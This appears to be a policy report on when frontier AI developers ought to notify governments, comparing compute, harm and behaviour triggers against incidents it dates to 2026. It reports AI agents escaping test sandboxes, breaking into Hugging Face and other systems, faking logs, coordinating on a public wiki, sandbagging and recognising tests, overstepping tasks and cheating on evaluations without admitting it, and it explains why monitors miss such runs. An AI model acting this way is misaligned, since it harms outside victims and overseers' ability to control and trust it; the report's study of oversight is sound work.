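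Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, before counting the work of designing the tasks. A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow from 12 hours to 32 in under six months, so even these tasks would not stay hard for long.

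Some of the abilities that matter most for AI research have no automatic score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models still lack judgement that research requires, but the results depend on the opinions of human graders. Graders would also have to decide when a model had improved enough to cross a threshold.

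### Thresholds that companies decide by judgement

When models failed easy tests of a dangerous skill, the developer could safely conclude that they were below the threshold. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is above the threshold, because a test is usually simpler than the real task. The developer then has to judge whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of each new model, show this happening during 2026. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap in scores" on many tests. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card, explains that the model had reached the top of many of the tests, so Anthropic made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risk remained low.

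The hardest judgment concerned Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which covers help with creating novel weapons. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and kept the previous biological safeguards on the version for general release.

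The same thing happened with Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agreed that the model was below the threshold but asked what kind of higher number would have crossed it.

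Anthropic may have been right each time. But if companies had to notify the government only after concluding that a model had crossed the threshold, none of these three decisions would have led to a notice, even though Anthropic was unsure about two of them. A better rule would require notice when a company can no longer show that its model is below the threshold. This would produce more false alarms, but a short notice takes little effort.

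### When a company changes its own thresholds

According to *RSP Evaluations*, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a given threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. When Anthropic introduces a significantly more capable model, it must discuss how that model affects its last risk report.

A good technical argument for this change is that if the tests no longer distinguish between models, a yes-or-no answer suggests more precision than the evidence supports. A longer explanation may then be more honest. OpenAI gave sandbagging and autonomous replication a lower status in its 2025 framework for a similar reason.

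Mowshowitz replies that such assessments have become "a function of vibes", in which the company collects a lot of data and then decides how it feels about the data. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but objects to one on AI research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its Autonomy Threat Model 2 threshold, only days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

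The disagreement depends partly on what the threshold should measure. In June, Anthropic had argued that Mythos 5 remained well below the ability of its human engineers, and METR's test results supported this. The two measurements could both be right, because a company can nearly double the speed of its research without being able to replace a single engineer. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for "dramatically" accelerating AI progress, but tests cannot determine whether a factor of 1.9 counts as dramatic.

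If a government relies on companies' own thresholds, as the EU Code of Practice does with its risk tiers, a company could avoid having to notify it by rewriting its policy after seeing the test results. To prevent this, the government could require the company to judge each model by the thresholds in force when the model's training began, as well as by any newer ones. The company could still improve its policy.

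### Models that recognise a test

Testers also have to consider whether a model can recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Li and colleagues examined 12 models using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing best. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so the problem is probably growing.

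The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would think about it unprompted or act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being in a test in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The rate of recognition may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

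The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that remarked on being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research to train models not to misbehave covertly. The misbehaviour became less common, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

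One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. That was sensible, and a notification rule could likewise treat such a result as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

### Models that underperform

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skilled evaluators would notice. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had trained any of the models.

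After 160 person-hours, the evaluators had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly suspected all three ordinary ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

The experiment also found that training an underperforming model on a single correct worked example from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes raised ordinary models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding capabilities. This ambiguity matters little for a capability threshold, because either way the higher score better reflects what the model can do.

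The researchers deliberately made the models underperform, and they warn that such models may be easier to restore than one that underperforms because of its own goals. They also used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and tests with clear right answers. Evaluators can use the remedy only if the developer lets them train the model. In 2025, METR used AI to review the reasoning of GPT-5, a model in actual use, and judged that it was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high.

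Underperformance is a greater problem for detecting misalignment than for detecting misuse. A model with aims its developer would not accept might have a reason to hide its abilities from testers, while a model that would help any criminal who asked has no such reason of its own. Suppose ten models can break into a hospital's network, and two of them are misaligned and hide this ability in tests. Tests that identify the other eight would find 80% of the capable models but miss both models that might attack the hospital unprompted.

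This applies only to a misaligned model that recognises the test, has some reason to score low and can fail convincingly. A coding model that deletes failing tests so it can report success is also misaligned, but it may have no tendency to hide its abilities, and its capability scores may be accurate.

A model cannot lower its training compute by performing badly on tests, because the developer calculates that figure, often before the model exists. The figure may still be wrong, but the errors do not depend on what the model is trying to do. This could change if companies let AI agents keep the training records. Officials can also use compute to spot suspicious test results. Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from benchmark scores is off by about a factor of two on average, so if a model's scores suggested a hundredth of the compute its developer had declared, officials would have good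 reason to test it again.

### The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

A developer can also lower a score by changing the model. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

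| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Even without the removed material, the released model scored 81%, up from Kimi K3's 33.3%, which suggests that most of its hacking skill came from becoming better at programming in general. If a government had set a threshold at 85% on this test, only the uncut model would have crossed it.

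Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It also published the 90.5% figure, which a company trying to deceive a regulator would have had good reason to withhold. On this evidence, the cuts look like a modest safety measure.

Whether such a cut makes a model safer or only avoids the notification threshold depends on how easily someone could reverse it. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it further, perhaps on the same material the developer left out. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow methods of removing a dangerous ability can hide it instead. Leaving material out of training should be more reliable than trying to remove the knowledge from a finished model. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, so the new model may have kept what K3 had learned about hacking.

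Testers could settle much of this by spending a realistic amount of time and money trying to restore the ability before measuring it. If the score returned to 90% after a day's training, they should compare that figure with the threshold. If it stayed near 81% after weeks of serious work, Moonshot would deserve credit for a less dangerous model. Testers should also use tasks the developer has never seen, because a model could do badly on familiar tests while keeping the underlying skill.

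The cuts would not have helped Moonshot avoid a compute threshold. Under the EU's counting rules, the total for K3.1 Pro includes the compute used for Kimi K3 and for all later training, even if that training taught the model little about hacking.

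## Which trigger would have flagged the incidents of 2026, and when?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers and took over a stranger's website, without either company intending it. Four of these incidents offer a test of the three triggers, though the public record is much fuller for some than for others.

When the incidents happened, the EU's threshold and incident duties and California's incident law were in force, but the New York and Illinois laws were not. US officials finished their capability framework only in early August, too late to cover most of the incidents.

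California's narrow rule on deception was therefore the only behaviour trigger clearly in force. To judge behaviour triggers more fairly, we can also consider a hypothetical broader rule that requires developers to report within 15 days of seeing one of their models get past its limits and reach an outside system, even if no harm resulted.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in one of these experiments reached the internet on 26 May from an environment that should have kept it offline. An internal team saw this kind of activity before the end of the month. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and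 on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal server. The security team rebuilt it and closed some of the routes they had used, but by 8 July the agents were online again. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face on the open web, and over the following weekend agents took control of parts of that company's systems. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

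Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police, but could not say whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore caught the break-in first, but about six weeks earlier OpenAI staff had seen the escape that led to it.

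If OpenAI had to file a threshold notice, it would have been due around the start of pre-training, weeks or months before the break-in. OpenAI describes the internal model that did most of the damage as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models. Both very probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, since GPT-4 had already done so in 2023. Whether the internal model needed a notice depends on whether the EU Act covers internal use, which is unsettled. No separate notice was due in any case if it shared a pre-training run with a model for which OpenAI had already filed one.

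Under the broad behaviour trigger, the reporting period would have started in late May and a report would have been due by the middle of June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. If only the alert of 27 June had counted, the report would have been due by 12 July, after the agents had entered. A 72-hour deadline, like the one in Illinois, would have required a report on that alert by 30 June.

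This assumes that what one team saw counts as the company's knowledge. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not know of the agents' improvised message board or understand its significance. A company could honestly argue that it had not yet discovered an incident, even though some of its employees saw it happen.

A harm trigger could hardly have flagged the incident before the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were involved, so under the EU Code's five-day deadline a report would have been due by 25 July, two weeks after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

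The victim of a cyberattack can have reporting duties too. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that European data protection law requires notice of a personal data breach within 72 hours where feasible, whether or not the attacker is human. EU cybersecurity law requires some organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours. Hugging Face is based in the United States, so these rules may not have applied to it. Even if they had, its report would have described an attack by an unidentified agent, because only OpenAI could connect the break-in to a misaligned model.

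### Why state law arguably required no report

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in. The three categories that require harm clearly did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The remaining category, deception, has three conditions.

OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This resembles cheating an examiner, so it may count as deceiving their developer. But in July, outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

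The exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply to OpenAI's evaluation, which measured hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The main obstacle was the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. The financial harm was limited, and many other things would have had to happen before this break-in led to the mass casualties or damage that the law is meant to address.

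Evidence published since then strengthens the case for a report. Mission Local reports that a METR investigation found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is strong evidence of deception. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that the incident revealed no greater risk, although the statute concerns a very specific kind of risk.

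California's Office of Emergency Services said on 10 August, more than two weeks before METR's findings came out, that the incident fell below the threshold. It does not appear to have changed its view. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

If the deception trigger fired at all, it probably did so only after investigators had studied the logs, by which time the break-in was public knowledge. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in response to public news, without a report.

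### Why EU law arguably did require one

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident also fell outside the Act because of the research exemption.

The strongest case for a duty rests on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the internal model, but it also says that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI was the provider of a released model that was involved in the incident, and the research exemption would matter much less.

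The incident must also have caused one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. HSF Kramer wrote in July that this would depend on consequences still under investigation. The stolen credentials, the copied repositories and the work of securing dozens of servers could together amount to serious harm to property.

Small changes to the facts would weaken both arguments. If the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had never joined in, only a model OpenAI did not plan to release would have attacked Hugging Face, and any duty would depend on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. If the agents had entered the servers and left without copying anything, serious harm would be much harder to show. The internal model would be no less dangerous in either case, so the qualification "If We're Lucky" in the full title of Bastians and Herbosch's article should be taken seriously.

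OpenAI did tell the AI Office, though it is less clear when, or whether it sent a formal incident report. An unsigned web article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. The article is a weak source, and the official's statement seems to conflict with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both could be true if the Commission had not told the European Parliament.

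### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

From May to June, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, to pass messages to one another. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the agents were working on ordinary, harmless web searches. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them as trading answers to a timed test.

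Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of agents acting without permission. They told Reuters they had counted more than 15,000 edits, and later reports put the number of posts at about 18,000. Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day and called it a case of misalignment.

OpenAI may have noticed before the researchers did. The researchers say that OpenAI employees "repeatedly" visited the site after the agents began posting, according to CPO Magazine. Mowshowitz adds that visits from OpenAI's network addresses came just before the activity stopped, and infers that the company knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. The inference is reasonable but unproven, because a network address shows that somebody at OpenAI opened the page, not that anyone in authority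 understood it. There is firmer evidence that the company was slow to speak. Reuters established that its leaders had known for weeks before they said anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Under a behaviour trigger, the reporting deadline depends on when the company learned of the behaviour. If responsible staff had understood the posts by the end of June, the broad rule would have required a report by mid-July. If OpenAI first learned of them in late August, the deadline would have been in mid-September. California's actual law did not cover the episode, according to Mission Local. A threshold notice for the models behind the agents would probably have been due before May, but outsiders do not know which models they were.

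A harm trigger probably would not have fired, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage. OpenAI still filed an incident report with the European Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this later in September but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay".

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. Writing on a wiki that accepts public edits is not obviously a cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, and none of the Code's other categories seems to fit. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had placed on the EU market. The Commission had gained the power to fine OpenAI a month earlier, and OpenAI may have decided that reporting was safer than arguing about whether it had to.

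The filing is therefore weak evidence of what the law requires, and OpenAI has not reported incidents consistently. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report about another security problem, the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

### Four intrusions by Claude models

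Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four intrusions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skill. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

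Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A more sympathetic reading is that the models believed what their developer had told them. Both readings are partly right. A trigger should not depend on a finding of misalignment, because a developer can usually establish that its model entered another company's system long before anyone agrees on why.

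A broad behaviour trigger would have covered all four cases, and each report would have been due 15 days after Anthropic noticed the intrusion. California's deception rule would have covered none of them, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The EU's five-day deadline may have applied to any intrusion that was serious enough.

As with Claude Mythos Preview, it is unclear whether Anthropic owed the EU a threshold notice for every model involved. Any notices it owed would have been due during training, before the hacking tests on the finished models. The unsigned article mentioned above is the main evidence that Anthropic told the Commission about its first disclosed incidents before the public heard of them. Whatever Anthropic sent did not settle the matter, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI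 and Anthropic about safety incidents. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the AI Office wanted detailed information on what had happened during the companies' cybersecurity tests.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

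If the effects were minor, most harm triggers would not have fired. The broad behaviour trigger would have required a report by early or mid-July if OpenAI noticed the breach when it happened. It is not publicly clear when the company noticed or who noticed first.

This case also shows that it matters who receives a report, not only when. The EU's rules require companies to report to the AI Office and European authorities, and California's require them to report to a state agency. OpenAI could have complied with both without informing the Australian government. A threshold notice to the AI Office might have come months earlier, but it would not have helped the people running the Medicare portal.

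### The four cases side by side

The table assumes that the models involved were above the EU's compute threshold. "Broad rule" means the imagined duty to report within 15 days.

| Event | EU threshold notice | Harm trigger | Behaviour trigger | Who noticed first | What authorities received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Weeks or months before, if the Act covered the internal model | EU: 25 July, if the harm was serious enough. California: none | California: arguably none. Broad rule: mid-June | OpenAI staff saw the escape in late May; Hugging Face caught the break-in | OpenAI told the AI Office |
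| German wiki, May to June | Probably before May, if the Act covered the models | No clear harm | California: none. Broad rule: between mid-July and mid-September | Disputed: OpenAI staff by June, or outside researchers in August | An incident report to the Commission, on an undisclosed date |
| Four Claude intrusions, disclosed July to September | Before the tests, if the Act covered the models | EU: within five days of awareness, if the breaches were serious enough. California: none | California: none, for lack of concealment. Broad rule: 15 days after Anthropic noticed | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic reportedly told the Commission about the first cases |
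| Medicare portal, June | Probably before June, if the Act covered the model | Effects probably too minor | Broad rule: early or mid-July, if OpenAI noticed at once | Unclear | The Australian government heard in September |

In every row the threshold notice would have come first, but none of the notices would have contained information about the event in that row. The AI Office would have received similar compute figures for dozens of other models, most of which are not known to have broken into anything. An official could have used OpenAI's notice to ask how the company kept its models isolated during tests, but would have found no reason in it to ask in June in particular.

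Officials would have learned from incident reports what had happened and to whom, but under the laws in force the reports would have arrived after the damage, if at all. The broad rule works best in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI staff saw the escape weeks before agents attacked another company. It is the only trigger that combines a specific warning with time to act on it.

That advantage is real but easy to exaggerate. OpenAI knew far more than any agency would have learned from a short report, yet its staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. An official who read a few lines in June saying that an agent had reached the internet through a software server might not have understood why it mattered. The report would have helped only if someone with technical knowledge had read it and been able to insist on a pause.

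GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists independent researchers, AI companies, the victims of break-ins and government evaluators as the sources from which the public learned of the year's incidents. It does not list mandatory reports. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

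### Spotting one bad run among millions

Both kinds of incident trigger depend on detection, which was poor in the two best-documented cases. Küsters argues that the main difficulty at OpenAI was reviewing the agents' reasoning, rather than concealment. Some agents seem to have acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were acting improperly. But a company that runs agents millions of times cannot have people read all that reasoning, and an automated monitor produces too many false alerts.

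To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company runs agents 10 million times and they break out in 1,000 of those runs. A monitor catches 90% of the breakouts and wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary runs. It produces 900 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is real. Staff who are used to dismissing false alerts may well dismiss a real one.

OpenAI's later account suggests that communication failed as well. Employees saw the escape in May, and a monitor issued an alert in June, but nobody stopped the tests in response. A duty to report could help with this kind of failure, because a company facing a legal deadline has to decide who must hear about an alert. It would help much less with behaviour that nobody has seen.

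Some of that behaviour almost certainly remains undiscovered. Axios reports that within hours of the wiki story, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller and other volunteers began finding more sites where agents had gathered. If amateurs can find such sites with ordinary searches, developers presumably can too, but they have less reason to publish the results.

Outsiders also struggle to establish when a company became aware of an incident, and most deadlines depend on that date. OpenAI let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, according to Mission Local. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The late-May sighting and most of the activity on the wiki fell outside the period they could investigate. An OpenAI spokesperson told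 Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on the break-in.

### How much weight four cases can bear

The late-May sighting looks like an obvious warning in hindsight. OpenAI makes a similar point in its technical report, saying only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A fair test would count how often staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission and nothing serious followed. No developer has published that number. The broad rule would have worked with little effort if there were three such sightings a year, but if there were three thousand, the report that mattered might have been lost among the others.

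It is unclear how to count the incidents. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board at OpenAI and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could count that as one incident or as hundreds, and the choice would greatly change the false-alarm rate.

The four cases also come from two companies, and OpenAI accounts for three of them. This may reflect which companies looked for incidents and disclosed them more than whose models behave worst. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), and Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access.

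Less dramatic cases may be better tests of a behaviour trigger, although they receive less attention. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The harm was negligible, but the model had plainly gone beyond its task, and Anthropic voluntarily reported the incident to the government.

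The four cases cannot show which incidents a compute threshold would miss, because they all probably involved large models from leading developers. A small, efficient model that misbehaved on a hobbyist's computer would be less likely to make the news. None of the four incidents killed or injured anyone, so they also show little about how quickly developers would report if a harm trigger clearly applied.

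## Does crossing a threshold say anything about misalignment?

In each of the 2026 incidents, an Article 52 notice could have reached the AI Office before anything went wrong, but it would have contained little more than a compute figure. Supporters of thresholds can argue that officials could still have used the figure to identify the right models, because a misaligned model can do great damage only if it is powerful. Critics can reply that knowing how powerful a model is does not help predict how it will use that power.

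### Capability as a necessary condition

A small model that pursues the wrong goal may ruin a spreadsheet, but it cannot take over a hospital's network if it lacks the skill to get in. For misalignment to end in catastrophe, the model must be able to cause one, must try, and must get past whatever stands in its way:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three probabilities are 1%, 10% and 50%. The risk is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If tests show that the model has the necessary skills, the first probability rises to 100% and the risk to 5%, or one in 20. The risk is a hundred times higher, although nobody has learned anything about the model's aims. The true increase might be larger, since a more capable model is probably better at getting round safeguards.

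Researchers and companies already use capability to decide where to look for misalignment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risks from the AI agents in use inside four frontier developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 policy tied its commitments on misalignment to a capability threshold.

The best recent support for the argument comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.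 They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and judged the company's report quite inadequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

If the main reason to think a model is safe is that it lacks some ability, evidence that it has gained that ability removes that reason, even if its behaviour has not changed. A government could learn of this from a threshold notice.

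The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But METR had reasoned similarly before. When METR (2025) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it thought some hidden misaligned reasoning was possible but unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

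### The line has to be in the right place

The argument works only if the threshold is close to the level of capability that would make misalignment catastrophic. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is well below that level. Training Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, very probably took far more compute, and METR still found the model's limited capabilities reassuring. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP today may be years behind the best ones, so crossing the threshold is very little reason to feel less reassured.

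A threshold for automating AI research would be more relevant to misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data than the October review. It concluded that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before models become dangerous. An official told only that a model had crossed the threshold therefore could not infer that the model was dangerous.

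It is becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not use them to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the general trend in capabilities and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. The model also sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

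So the reassurance can weaken well before anyone can say that a model has crossed a threshold. A government that waits for a clear crossing may be notified late, even if the capability argument is right.

### Models that cheat and models that can do harm

Critics argue that capability tests measure what a model can do and so don't measure misalignment, which concerns how it actually behaves. METR separates the two in its own work. In a June progress report, METR (2026) treats alignment under the question "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" It charts incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was, neither of which involves compute or skill.

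On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

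The test covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
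| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, is also extremely good at hacking. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the model completed all 12 tests, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result shows its ability, not how it behaves for the public.

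Officials who ranked models by hacking skill would want to examine GPT-6.2 Astra before almost any other, even though it cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's test. The results do not mean that capable models generally behave better. The seven best scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they may reflect how those two companies train their models. The scores of Google's three models in the table vary by a factor of nearly eight.

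### How much the cheating rates can show

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but small gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference. With 25 scenarios and five repeats, each model has at least 125 runs, so a single run can change its rate by up to 0.8 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6.2 Sol could easily disappear if Gray Swan repeated the test.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them to raise their scores. Counts of cheating still depend on the tool used to detect it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own counts reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

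Cheating on ordinary tasks may be a sign of more serious misalignment, although the agent that deleted another team's file may only have been careless. Cawley's (2026) article on the Gray Swan results quotes this argument in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and there is some experimental support for it. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse kinds of misaligned behaviour. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason for concern about misalignment in a way that a high compute figure is not.

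A low rate of misbehaviour is less informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a company reports a good score on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training improved the model's conduct in general or just taught it to do well on such tests.

The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each episode does. In July AISI published a study of cheating in hacking tests, which counted a model as cheating when it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns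 about forbidden actions and then carried them out. AISI warned that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, since a stronger model may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect.

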